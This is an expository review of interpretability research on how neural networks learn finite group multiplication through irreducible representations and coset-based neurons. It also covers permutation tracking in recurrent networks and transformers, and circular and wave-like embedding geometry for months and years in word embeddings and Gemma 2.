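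Across all seven groups, the irreps a network used accounted for 94% to 100% of the variance of its input weights. The evidence for the algorithm was less consistent. In the networks without attention, keeping only the ρ(ab) terms lowered the loss for all five non-commutative groups. For both cyclic groups it raised the loss more than 400-fold, though the loss was still far below chance level. The researchers also did not fully explain how ReLU units multiply matrices. In the S_5 network, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons' activity. Terms in a or b alone accounted for 77%, and the remaining 12% did not fit the algorithm.

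### Which irreps a network uses

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S_5 that differed only in their random seed, and the choice of irreps varied considerably between them. Most often, a network used exactly two irreps, typically the sign and standard ones. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, as Marchetti and colleagues' formula predicts for one-hot inputs, but they did not learn the remaining irreps in strict order of dimension.

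These results don't contradict the margin theorem. It predicts every nontrivial irrep of S_5, but that solution requires 1,190 squaring units, too many for a network with 128 hidden units. The theory is harder to reconcile with the fact that the networks learned the standard irrep much more often than sign-standard, the other four-dimensional irrep, which is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign. With one-hot inputs, the formulas of Marchetti and colleagues and of Tian depend only on an irrep's dimension and on whether it is real, so they give the same result for both. Chughtai and colleagues even report that sign-standard gives better performance for the same total weight.

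No theorem yet predicts which irreps an ordinary network will use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, says that researchers still discover this only after training, and that such a theorem would have to explain the data in the tables from these runs.

### Neurons that sort elements into cosets

Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture, training 128 networks on S_5 and 100 on S_6, and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to most neurons took only a few distinct values, in a pattern that matched the group's subgroups.

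A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. In S_3, the identity and the reflection that leaves corner 1 of the triangle in place form a subgroup. Multiplying both by some element g on the left produces a left coset, which consists of all the elements that move corner 1 to the same place as g does. The three left cosets divide the six elements into pairs. Suppose a weight vector assigns one value to each coset:

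| Corner 1 moves to | Elements of the coset | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | Identity, reflection that fixes corner 1 | 1 |
| Corner 2 | One rotation, reflection that fixes corner 3 | 0 |
| Corner 3 | The other rotation, reflection that fixes corner 2 | −1 |

Like the earlier function that depends only on whether corner 1 stays in place, this weight vector has no sign component, because each coset contains one reflection and one non-reflection. Its weights average zero, so its power share is 1. The same holds for any three values once their average is subtracted, so both accounts can fit the same weights.

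Such neurons can test the product of two elements without multiplying any matrices. In the product ab, b acts first. Let the weight v(b) be −1, 0 or 1 when b moves corner 1 to corner 1, 2 or 3. Let u(a) be 1, 0 or −1 when the corner that a moves to corner 1 is corner 1, 2 or 3. The sum u(a) + v(b) is zero exactly when a moves corner 1 back to its place after b has acted. The neuron is therefore inactive for every product in the coset of elements that leave corner 1 in place. A ReLU unit is also inactive when the sum is negative, so other neurons have to cover those cases. In S_5, there are 25 such tests, one for each object and each position it can move to, and together they identify the product.

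More than 99% of the neurons in these networks were at least somewhat concentrated on the cosets of a subgroup. For the vast majority, the variance within the cosets was less than a millionth of the neuron's total variance. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that fit no subgroup, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S_5. They found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

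Their account also explains why the scores resemble characters. Suppose a network scores an answer c by counting the corners that c and ab move to the same place. In S_3, the count is 3 if c is correct, 0 if c differs from ab by a rotation and 1 if it differs by a reflection. These numbers are the character values 2, −1 and 0 with 1 added to each. Adding 1 to every answer's score doesn't change the prediction.

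### What cosets do not explain

In S_3, every function that is constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup and averages zero lies in a single irrep. This is not true of most subgroups of S_5, such as the subgroup of 12 even permutations that leave one particular object of the five in place. The function that equals 1 on this subgroup and 0 elsewhere, minus its average, has 44% of its power in the standard irrep, 44% in the sign-standard irrep and 11% in the sign irrep.

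The trained neurons did not have such mixtures. Their values on the different cosets made the contributions of all irreps but one cancel. Neurons for the same subgroup sometimes used different irreps in different runs. Stander and colleagues could not explain this but suggested that margin maximization might be responsible. The margin theorem provides such an explanation for squaring units, so the irrep prediction accounts for a pattern that cosets alone do not explain.

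The coset account has less experimental support than it first seemed. Stander and colleagues altered the trained networks in several ways, with the effects they expected. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss from 0.000002 to less than a trillionth. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks trained on C_53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset algorithm is impossible there. All the interventions still changed performance in the same direction as before. The absolute-value intervention lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The intervention results are therefore compatible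 with the coset algorithm but do not favor it over other explanations.

### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that accounts for both observations. For each irrep ρ, the network uses a finite set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute, which they call a ρ-set. For the two-dimensional irrep of S_3, the obvious choice is the three vectors from the center of the triangle to its corners, since every rotation or reflection of the triangle permutes them.

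The network has a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors in the set. Its weights for a first input x, a second input y and an answer z are, up to scale,

u(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, v(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′, w(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

where a is a fixed vector shared by all the neurons for that set. Each weight is a combination of the entries of ρ, so it lies in one irrep. The value of v(y) depends only on where ρ(y) moves b′, so it is also constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved the converse as well. Any weight vector that lies in one irrep and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup must have this form.

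For S_3, let the three corner vectors have length 1 and choose a so that its inner products with them are 1, 0 and −1. The coset neuron described above is the one for which b and b′ both point to corner 1. Whatever the inputs, three of the nine neurons are active, with outputs of 1, 2 and 1. Each neuron is active only when the product doesn't move a certain corner to a certain place. It subtracts its output from the scores of answers that make this move and adds half its output to the rest. The three outputs sum to 4 and the correct answer gets half of each, so it scores 2. Two of the wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1.

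The totals are the same for every pair of inputs, because the score of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is correct. Together, the neurons therefore compute a function of the matrix ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹), although no single neuron contains or multiplies a full matrix. The result is close to that of the algorithm described by Chughtai and colleagues, and the parts are close to those described by Stander and colleagues.

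Counting the neurons also suggests why the standard irrep of S_5 is more common than sign-standard. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, and the irreps differ in the size of their smallest usable set:

| Irrep of S_5 | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (d = 4) | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard (d = 4) | 10 | 100 |
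| Second five-dimensional | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

According to Wu and colleagues, the order of the irreps in this table matches how often the networks in the earlier experiment learned them. The sign irrep, which needs only two neurons, fits the pattern too. The match is suggestive, but they found it after the frequencies were known. Some of the earlier networks also learned the second five-dimensional irrep with only 128 hidden units, too few for a complete circuit, so the count is not an absolute limit.

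### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues required each explanation of a network to yield a proof that the network is accurate, because an explanation can seem complete and still omit something essential. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove its accuracy without checking every input.

Their program takes the weights of a trained network and constructs an idealized version that follows the explanation exactly. For the ρ-set explanation, the idealized network has the same margin on every pair, so one evaluation is enough to find the margin. The program then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. On any pair where the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must give the right answer. The share of such pairs is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

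The researchers applied this to 100 networks trained on S_5, each with 128 hidden units. Checking every pair directly took 2.20 seconds per network on average and showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and gave a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4%. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. It was at least 95% for 45 of the 100.

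Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In 45 networks, either the vector a varied across neurons or some of the pairs (b, b′) had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. Networks with a varying a also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had ended at a poor local minimum. The explanation covered fewer networks on A_5, where inspection showed that 78% deviated from it, compared with 48% on S_4.

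A similar program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation of the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a bound involves choices, and some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. But the explanation only requires u and v to cancel for products in a certain coset. It doesn't specify how large their sum should be for other products, and if that sum is close to zero too often, the network makes mistakes.

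### A predicted basis and a predicted algorithm

All 100 networks on S_5 had neurons that each used a single irrep, including those whose accuracy the program could not guarantee. So the theory's prediction about the basis in which the weights are simple held for many more of these networks than the best available account of the algorithm did. Wu and colleagues also observed rank-one coefficient matrices, with the output matrix proportional to the product of the input matrices, which He and colleagues proved for squaring units about two years later.

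Knowing the basis narrows down the possible algorithms but does not identify which one the network uses. For example, the power share cannot distinguish a coset neuron from a neuron on S_5 whose weights are the character of the standard irrep. The latter would have a power share of 1, but it could not be a coset neuron because its largest weight would be at the identity alone, while a coset neuron has equal weights on all the elements of a coset.

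The same gap exists in modular addition. The scores of the 2023 transformer were close to a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)). If a network instead adds up ReLU units with waves of one frequency and evenly spread phases, Wu and colleagues show, drawing on earlier work, that each score is proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is zero when the two hands on the dial point in opposite directions. This frequency then gives no information about the answer, so the network needs other frequencies. Both networks use the same waves, but only the second has this weakness. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a description that covers both. The numbers on which a neuron responds positively form an "approximate coset", and the network finds the answer by intersecting several of these sets. The description applies even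 when the modulus is prime and there are no exact cosets to use.

Theory can sometimes predict the algorithm too, as He and colleagues showed for infinitely wide squaring networks on certain commutative groups. No comparable derivation exists for the ReLU networks on S_5, so researchers had to find the algorithm by inspecting trained weights.

### Operations that are not group products

In all these experiments, the network had to learn the group's product. *Learning words in groups* (2025) extends the task to group words, which are expressions such as a²b or aba⁻¹. A network with one hidden layer learned these operations too, again with a delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing. How much data it needed depended on the group, the word and the network's width.

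A group word can have less symmetry than the product ab. For any g and h, multiplying a on the left by g and b on the right by h changes the product to g(ab)h. For a general word, the only symmetry that always remains is conjugation, where replacing a and b with gag⁻¹ and gbg⁻¹ changes the answer from w to gwg⁻¹. The theorems for group composition rely on the larger symmetry, so they don't automatically extend to other words.

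In a commutative group, the words keep enough symmetry for a simple prediction. The word a²b becomes 2a + b in modular addition, and the natural score is cos(w(2a + b − c)). Each weight vector should therefore still be a pure wave, but the weights for a should have twice the frequency of those for b and c, instead of all three having the same frequency.

For the general case, *Learning words in groups* represents the task as a three-dimensional array whose entry at (a, b, c) is 1 if c is the right answer for a and b, and 0 otherwise. The rank of the array is the smallest number of products u(a)v(b)w(c) that add up to it. Since two squaring units can calculate one such product, a network needs few neurons to represent an array of low rank. The paper combines this argument with the group's fusion algebra, a record of which irreps appear in the product of two irreps.

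*Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) moves further from groups by studying algebras, which are vector spaces with a rule for multiplying vectors. In n dimensions, an n×n×n array of numbers specifies the rule. Every such array defines an algebra, so the multiplication need not be associative and elements need not have inverses. The theorems on group composition make no prediction for a typical array. These algebras could therefore serve as a control for the theory, by showing what features networks learn when the operation is precisely defined but lacks the symmetry of a group.

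## Do the predictions hold for deep, recurrent and attention networks?

Most of the theorems so far concern networks with one hidden layer. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that a symmetry organizes every layer of a deeper network, but their theorem is weaker because it leaves the weights of individual neurons largely undetermined. Researchers have also worked out how a deep or recurrent network could use irreps to multiply many group elements efficiently, but there is much less evidence about whether trained networks do this.

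### Equivariance from layer to layer

A deep network is equivariant from end to end if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. Shahverdi and colleagues show that if such a network's weights are identifiable, some choice of weights that computes the same function makes every layer equivariant, with the group acting in some way on each layer's neurons. The hidden layers therefore cannot break the symmetry and restore it only at the end.

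A network's weights are identifiable if its function determines them, apart from a few changes that leave the function the same. One can always reorder the neurons of a hidden layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match. With tanh units, one can also flip the sign of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. More precisely, the weights are identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function results from exactly one combination of these changes.

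For a group element g, the proof changes the first layer's weights to have the same effect as transforming the input by g, and changes the last layer's weights to undo g at the output. Because the network is equivariant, it still computes the same function. By identifiability, a unique reordering of the neurons in each hidden layer (with sign flips, for tanh) then connects the old weights to the new ones. Since the reorderings are unique, those for g and h must combine into the one for gh. They therefore form a representation of the group, and each layer is equivariant with respect to it.

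The theorem guarantees only that *some* suitable choice of weights exists, because a network can contain neurons that don't affect its output. For example, take two hidden neurons with input weights (1, 1) and (2, 3) and output weights −2 and 0. The network computes −2σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the activation function, so swapping the inputs doesn't change the output. The input weights (2, 3) break the symmetry, but the second neuron doesn't affect the output because its output weight is 0. Setting these input weights to zero makes the layer equivariant without changing the function.

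Mathematicians have proved identifiability, in the sense the theorem needs, for several kinds of fully connected network:

- networks with tanh units, or with activations from a large family of sigmoid-like functions
- networks whose units compute a power zᵐ, if m is large compared with the layer widths
- linear networks whose hidden layers all have the same width

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, give each position in a sequence a weighted average of information from other positions. They usually contain several heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. For deep attention networks, the proof covers only a single head without the usual softmax. Identifiability remains an open question for softmax attention and for deep ReLU networks. The theory also leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, so it does not yet cover standard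 transformers.

### Irreps in a layer and irreps in a neuron

The reorderings of a hidden layer form a representation, so they decompose into irreps. Schur's lemma then implies that, in suitable coordinates, the weight matrix between two equivariant layers has a separate block for each irrep.

Those coordinates are usually combinations of neurons. For example, suppose a layer has four tanh neurons on C_4 whose weight vectors are the four shifts of (3, 0, −1, −2). Shifting the input permutes the neurons, so the layer is equivariant, and its permutation representation contains each irrep of C_4 once. But each neuron has a power share of only 0.71.

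Symmetry forces a tanh neuron to carry a single irrep only if every group element maps the neuron to itself or its negative. For addition modulo 113, only neurons with constant weights meet this condition, and the same is true for a single real squaring neuron. Apart from duplicates, all other active neurons must come in sets of 113 shifted copies, like the blocks in Agrawal and Ostrowski's classification. The copied pattern need not be a wave. The margin and energy arguments do favor waves, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer.

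Shahverdi and colleagues also tested the layerwise prediction on the image networks they had encouraged to respect left-right mirror symmetry. They fitted a linear map to predict a layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. For the first hidden layer of a tanh network trained to reproduce its input, the median error was 2.9% for left-right mirroring and 15% for up-down mirroring, which they had not encouraged. With GELU units, the left-right error was 40% at that layer and 11% after the next linear layer.

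The probable reason is the identity σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, which holds for both GELU and ReLU. It allows two neurons with opposite weights to pass a value through the layer unchanged. The network can then be equivariant without permuting its neurons, which is one reason identifiability is hard to prove for ReLU.

The theorem also suggests that a group could permute whole attention heads. *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) reports an example from one unconstrained layer with 32 heads, which learned to turn three numbers a, b and c into the sums b + c, c + a and a + b, modulo 15. Twenty-six heads formed a single orbit with 15 positions, some of which held two or three matching heads. Two other heads were equivariant on their own. The remaining four did not fit the symmetry but accounted for only about 0.48% of the heads' total squared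 size.

The same 26 heads each formed patterns at several frequencies. In the 2023 transformer, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues found that a single frequency described each head well. Both arrangements are compatible with a symmetric layer, and the layerwise theorem does not determine which one training will produce.

Researchers have measured equivariance in larger image networks without looking for irreps. *SEIS* (2026) examined a network that labels the regions of photographs. In the network's encoder, equivariance fell and invariance rose with depth, and training on transformed images strengthened both.

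### Two layers and many inputs

The group composition task becomes much harder for a two-layer network as the number of inputs grows. In the setting of *Sequential Group Composition*, each hidden neuron raises a weighted sum of its k inputs to the kth power. The result contains the product of all k inputs, which the task requires, along with many unwanted terms that other neurons must cancel. For three inputs, this takes four neurons:

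24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³

In general, one product requires 2^(k−1) neurons. Marchetti and colleagues use k + 1 such products with different phases for each frequency, and a cyclic group has ⌊|G|/2⌋ frequencies apart from the constant one. Their construction therefore solves the task exactly if the number of neurons H satisfies

H ≥ (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊|G|/2⌋

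They compared this formula with 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups. The runs covered 21 group sizes (2 to 22), 21 widths (18 to 378 neurons) and products of two to six elements. Each run stopped when the loss had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps.

| Inputs | Neurons required for 11 elements | Largest group whose required width was tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 80 | 22 |
| 4 | 200 | 19 |
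| 5 | 480 | 7 |
| 6 | 1,120 | 3 |

The results were consistent with the formula. Networks somewhat narrower than the required width often reached a low loss through partial solutions, and their training tended to be unstable. The test is thorough for two to four inputs but limited for six, where the widest network was large enough only for groups of two or three elements. It measured the final loss, not the neurons' power shares, so it supports the predicted width more directly than the predicted features.

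The formula gives a sufficient width. A product of k numbers cannot be written as a sum of fewer than 2^(k−1) kth powers, so networks that form such products cannot avoid the exponential growth. The other factors might be reducible. For adding four numbers modulo 47, the formula gives 920 neurons, while the earlier margin-maximizing construction by Li, Liang and colleagues uses 2,944.

Non-commutative groups need more neurons because the number required for a sequence of k elements grows as d^(k+1), where d is the dimension of each irrep. The general construction needs 108 neurons for sequences of two elements of S_3 and 12,480 for sequences of five, which is more than the 7,776 possible sequences of five elements.

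### How depth avoids the exponential cost

Since group multiplication is associative, a network can multiply a few elements at a time. Marchetti and colleagues constructed two kinds of network that do this with squaring units.

A recurrent network reads its inputs one by one and updates a hidden state with the same weights at every step. One can be built from a two-layer network that multiplies two group elements, g₁ and g₂. That network outputs an encoding of g₁g₂, which can serve as the first input for the next multiplication, with g₃ as the second. Merging the output weights with the next step's input weights gives a single matrix that updates the hidden state. For a cyclic group of 11 elements, 30 neurons are enough for a product of any length.

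The other network multiplies neighboring pairs in parallel, then combines the results in a tree. For eight elements of the same group, it needs three hidden layers with 120, 60 and 30 neurons. A network with one hidden layer would need 5,760 neurons according to the width formula.

In both constructions, after a suitable reordering of the neurons, the matrix that carries information from one multiplication to the next has a separate block for each irrep, so the irreps do not mix. But Marchetti and colleagues chose these weights by hand and do not prove that gradient descent finds them.

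Marchetti and colleagues' evidence from training comes from recurrent networks on C_n × C_n, the group of shifts of an n×n grid whose edges wrap around. The networks learned the irreps one at a time. Their output weights specialized in individual irreps, and the matrix that updates the hidden state became approximately block-diagonal, as in the construction. Marchetti and colleagues describe this evidence as partial. It covers only commutative groups and does not show whether training finds the tree.

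### A dodecahedron in a recurrent network

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, provide evidence from a non-commutative group. They trained LSTMs and GRUs, two common types of recurrent network, to read a sequence of group elements and output the running product after each one. One of the groups was A_5 (the even permutations of five objects), which has the same structure as the group of rotations of a dodecahedron.

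Six networks that eventually learned the task almost perfectly first went through a stage in which they were right about a third of the time. During this stage, a network tracked where two particular objects had moved, which leaves three possible permutations. Zhang and Li averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 ways to place the two objects and looked for the directions in which the averages differed.

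In four of the networks, three directions were enough, and the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Each new input moved the averages as a rotation would, and the rotations multiplied approximately as the group elements do, so they form a three-dimensional irrep of A_5. The corners are a set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute, like the ρ-sets that Wu and colleagues found in networks with one hidden layer.

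The networks also used this structure. When Zhang and Li replaced only these components of the hidden state with those from another sequence, later predictions followed the other sequence's placement of the two objects. In the other two networks, both LSTMs, the relevant seven-dimensional subspace combined a three-dimensional component with a four-dimensional one. Across all six networks, predictions over the next 50 steps matched the transplanted state 90.0% to 99.9% of the time.

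This is stronger evidence for irreps than a high power share, because it shows matrices of an irrep acting on a state that affects the output. However, the dodecahedron describes only the average hidden states at an intermediate stage of training, and individual states vary around those averages. No theorem yet derives the dodecahedron from the training process, though the learning-order formula for two-layer networks with one-hot inputs favors small irreps, and the smallest nontrivial irreps of A_5 are three-dimensional.

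The order of learning was less regular on S_5. Three GRUs learned the sign of the permutation first, but one LSTM learned the task without a visible sign stage. It apparently began by tracking a single object, which corresponds to the four-dimensional standard irrep.

### Architectures that restrict the irreps

In some recurrent models, the connection with representations is exact. State space models, an alternative to transformers, update their hidden state with a matrix that depends on the current input. A sequence of inputs therefore produces a product of matrices. Shikder, Dey and Mináč (2026), in *Symmetry in Time*, prove that such a model can track a group at every sequence length exactly when the group is a quotient of the group generated by its matrices. (A quotient is what remains of a group when one ignores certain differences between its elements, as the sign does for permutations.)

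Most practical versions use diagonal matrices for speed. Diagonal matrices commute, so these models can track only commutative groups. On S_3, such a model can track the sign but not the two-dimensional irrep. Shikder and colleagues added channels that hold quaternions, four-part numbers whose product depends on their order. Trained only on final answers, the resulting model solved the group tasks in recent benchmarks exactly, with at most five numbers in its state.

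### Permutation tracking in language models

The most detailed study of transformers on this task is *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* by Li, Guo and Andreas (2025). They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already pretrained on text, on sequences of 100 permutations from S_3 or S_5. After each permutation, the model had to give the product so far.

The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the product or its sign from each layer. They also copied activations from one input to another to see which ones affected the answer. The models used one of two methods:

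- In the associative method, each layer combines the products of neighboring stretches, so the length that the model can handle grows exponentially with depth. This resembles the tree that Marchetti and colleagues constructed.
- In the parity-associative method, early layers compute the sign of the whole product, and later layers work out the rest in a similar tree-like way.

The sign irrep was easy to see in the parity-associative models. A probe could read the sign from early layers, and some attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations, which change the sign. These models also learned the sign for all 100 positions before they learned the full product, while associative models learned both together. In some associative models, a linear probe could not read the sign from any layer, and in others it could do so only from the last layer.

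The associative models could still use irreps despite that absence. Suppose an associative model represents S_3 by applying the matrices of the two-dimensional irrep to a typical vector in the plane. This gives six points on a circle, with even and odd permutations alternating. A linear readout can pick out each point, but no straight line separates the odd permutations from the even ones. Li, Guo and Andreas did not decompose the hidden states into irreps, so it is unknown whether the associative models use this arrangement.

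They plotted the hidden states of parity-associative models. On S_3, the six products formed a triangular prism, with the sign along its axis and a pair of products at each corner of the triangle. This matches a combination of the sign irrep and the two-dimensional irrep, but the match is almost guaranteed because S_3 has no other nontrivial irreps. Any variation between products that is unrelated to the sign must belong to the two-dimensional irrep.

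S_5 has six nontrivial irreps, so it could provide a real test. In one Pythia model, a three-dimensional plot showed the permutation's sign along one axis and four clusters that depended on the position of object 1. Any function of that position lies in the standard irrep once its average is removed. The plot therefore fits the sign and standard irreps, the combination that Chughtai and colleagues found most often in networks with one hidden layer. But three dimensions can show only part of a hidden state, and the study did not measure how much of the remaining variation lay in other irreps.

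The method a model learned depended on more than the group. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative methods. Pythia models tended towards the associative method if they were pretrained and the parity-associative method if they were not. Models trained first to predict the sign learned the parity-associative method. The task's symmetry was the same in all these cases, so it cannot explain the differences.

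### Transformers that learn only the simplest irreps

Smaller transformers often fail to learn the full product, and their failures have a simple description in terms of irreps. Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 elements from many groups. After the first few positions, most of these models knew only what the group's one-dimensional irreps reveal about the product. They guessed almost evenly among the elements that those irreps cannot distinguish. This predicts how often a model will be right when it has identified the correct set of candidates:

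| Group | Elements | One-dimensional irreps | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 6 | 2 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| D_5 | 10 | 2 | 20.0% | 20.0–20.1% |
| A_4 | 12 | 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| S_4 | 24 | 2 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| S_5 | 120 | 2 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

The models stayed at chance on A_5, whose only one-dimensional irrep is the trivial one. One-dimensional irreps assign numbers to the inputs, and multiplying numbers in a different order gives the same result. Consistent with this, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the models' predictions. Zhang and Li also proved that for long random sequences, no method that ignores order can do much better than the accuracies in the table.

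More training helped little. After five million updates, a transformer trained on S_4 gave reliable answers only for the first nine positions. A few models trained with a different setup went further. One of these, trained on S_4, also learned the information in the two-dimensional irrep but not in the three-dimensional ones.

Depth may explain much of the difference from the language models. Combining 100 permutations in a tree takes about seven layers, and these transformers had four. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found that small transformers could handle longer sequences when they had more layers. On long S_5 sequences, their models either learned the sign or stayed at chance, and those trained only on the final answer did not learn even the sign. Models that wrote down the running product after each element solved every length tested, because doing so lets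 a transformer work step by step like a recurrent network.

The sign can also appear late in models that do learn it. *PermuFormer* (2026) describes a transformer pretrained on several tasks about permutations. A linear probe could read the number of out-of-order pairs in a permutation from the model's initial representation. The sign depends only on whether this number is even or odd, but a probe could not read the sign until the model had begun to generate its answer.

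Zhang and Li also tested whether the learning-order formula for two-layer networks holds for transformers, using the group S_3 × C_3 with the formula's scores for the two factors matched. The transformers learned the C_3 factor accurately but only the sign of the S_3 factor, so the score alone did not predict what they would learn.

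## Can symmetric word statistics alone produce harmonics in language models?

In the permutation experiments, the models had to compose group elements. A model trained on ordinary text has no such task, but its activations for the twelve months still lie roughly on a circle. Karkada and colleagues attribute the circle to a symmetry in the text. They prove the connection for word embeddings. Their theory covers much less for transformers, where most of the evidence comes from comparing predicted shapes with measured activations.

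### From word counts to coordinates

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. The normalized co-occurrence of the two words is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

M_ij is zero if the words occur independently, and it lies between −2 and 2. If two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M_ij is 2/3, close to the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69).

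Karkada and different co-authors showed in 2025 that training word2vec, a standard embedding method, approximately amounts to finding the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. If φ_μ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_μ, then coordinate μ of word i's embedding is φ_μ(i)·√|λ_μ|.

The matrix M covers the whole vocabulary, so its eigenvectors need not have a simple relation to the months. But if the embeddings have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the inner products between embeddings reproduce M exactly. The inner products between the twelve month vectors are then the 12×12 block of M for the months. This block determines the arrangement of the month vectors up to rotation and reflection. If co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two months, the block is circulant and its eigenvectors are waves.

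In Wikipedia, about half of M's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear if the positive and negative parts of M each have the symmetry, which is approximately true of the data. Their predictions match the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves, but usually not the overall scale.

### Months on a closed loop

The normalized co-occurrence of two months in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If it falls by a factor q for each additional month, the embedding of month m is

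(a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), ...)

up to a common scale, where

aₙ² = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πn/12) + q²)

For q = 0.5, the waves have these strengths:

| Cycles per year | aₙ² | Radius relative to the first circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The slowest wave is the strongest for any q between 0 and 1, so a plot of the two leading principal components (the directions in which the points vary most) shows a circle. The next component rises and falls twice per lap, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings of 25,000 words from Wikipedia. They also found the predicted curves for the 365 dates of the year when they treated each date as a single word.

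In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The four leading eigenvectors had power shares between 0.86 and 0.99, compared with an average of about 0.17 for a random vector. The predicted and actual positions of the months in the first two circles had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

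The symmetry is only approximate. Exact symmetry requires the two eigenvalues of each circle to be equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Because "may" is usually a verb, Storan and colleagues kept only the 16% of its occurrences that looked like dates, which raised the similarity from 0.90 to 0.96.

Both studies computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training word2vec. Their results therefore test whether the word counts are symmetric. The claim that training would find the same embeddings rests on the 2025 result.

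### Years and places

Years do not form a loop, so moving every year forward by a decade pushes the last ten out of the range. The shifts therefore don't map the set of years onto itself, and no group of shifts acts on it. Co-occurrence can still depend only on the interval between two years, but the table is not circulant, and symmetry alone does not determine its eigenvectors.

Karkada and colleagues solve this case by using a special property of exponential decay. Suppose the years run from −1 to 1 on a rescaled axis, with so many of them that the table becomes a continuous function, exp(−|x − y|/σ). Applying this table to a function and then applying the differential operator (1 − σ² d²/dx²)/(2σ) returns the original function. The table and the operator therefore have the same eigenfunctions, which are sines and cosines because the operator contains only a second derivative. After centering,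 the conditions at the two ends allow only certain wavenumbers k:

tan k = −σk for the sines

tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines

Each wave has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so slow waves are again the strongest. For σ = 1, the first four waves complete about 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 cycles over the whole range, whereas waves on a closed loop would have to complete whole numbers of cycles. The leading components trace an open curve, and the embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 follow it closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. So many Wikipedia articles discuss the war years that their co-occurrences depart from the general pattern.

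The derivation of this result requires exponential decay as well as symmetry. There is no formula for the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced on a map, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically. They used a table in which co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, with constants they chose by eye. The leading patterns vary slowly across the country, as do those in real embeddings.

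Slow waves also explain why a linear probe can read a date or a location from an embedding. The probe approximates the straight line f(x) = x with a sum of the available waves, which is an ordinary Fourier series. For evenly spaced points on a loop, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of components. Twenty components reduce it to about 6% of the variance. In D dimensions, the guaranteed rate slows to r^(−1/D). On embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate.

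### The same shapes in a transformer

To test whether the predictions hold in language models, Karkada and colleagues recorded activations in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with two billion parameters, on short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The activations for months formed a circle and those for years formed an open curve, much like the shapes calculated from Wikipedia. The leading patterns for the states also resembled the slow waves.

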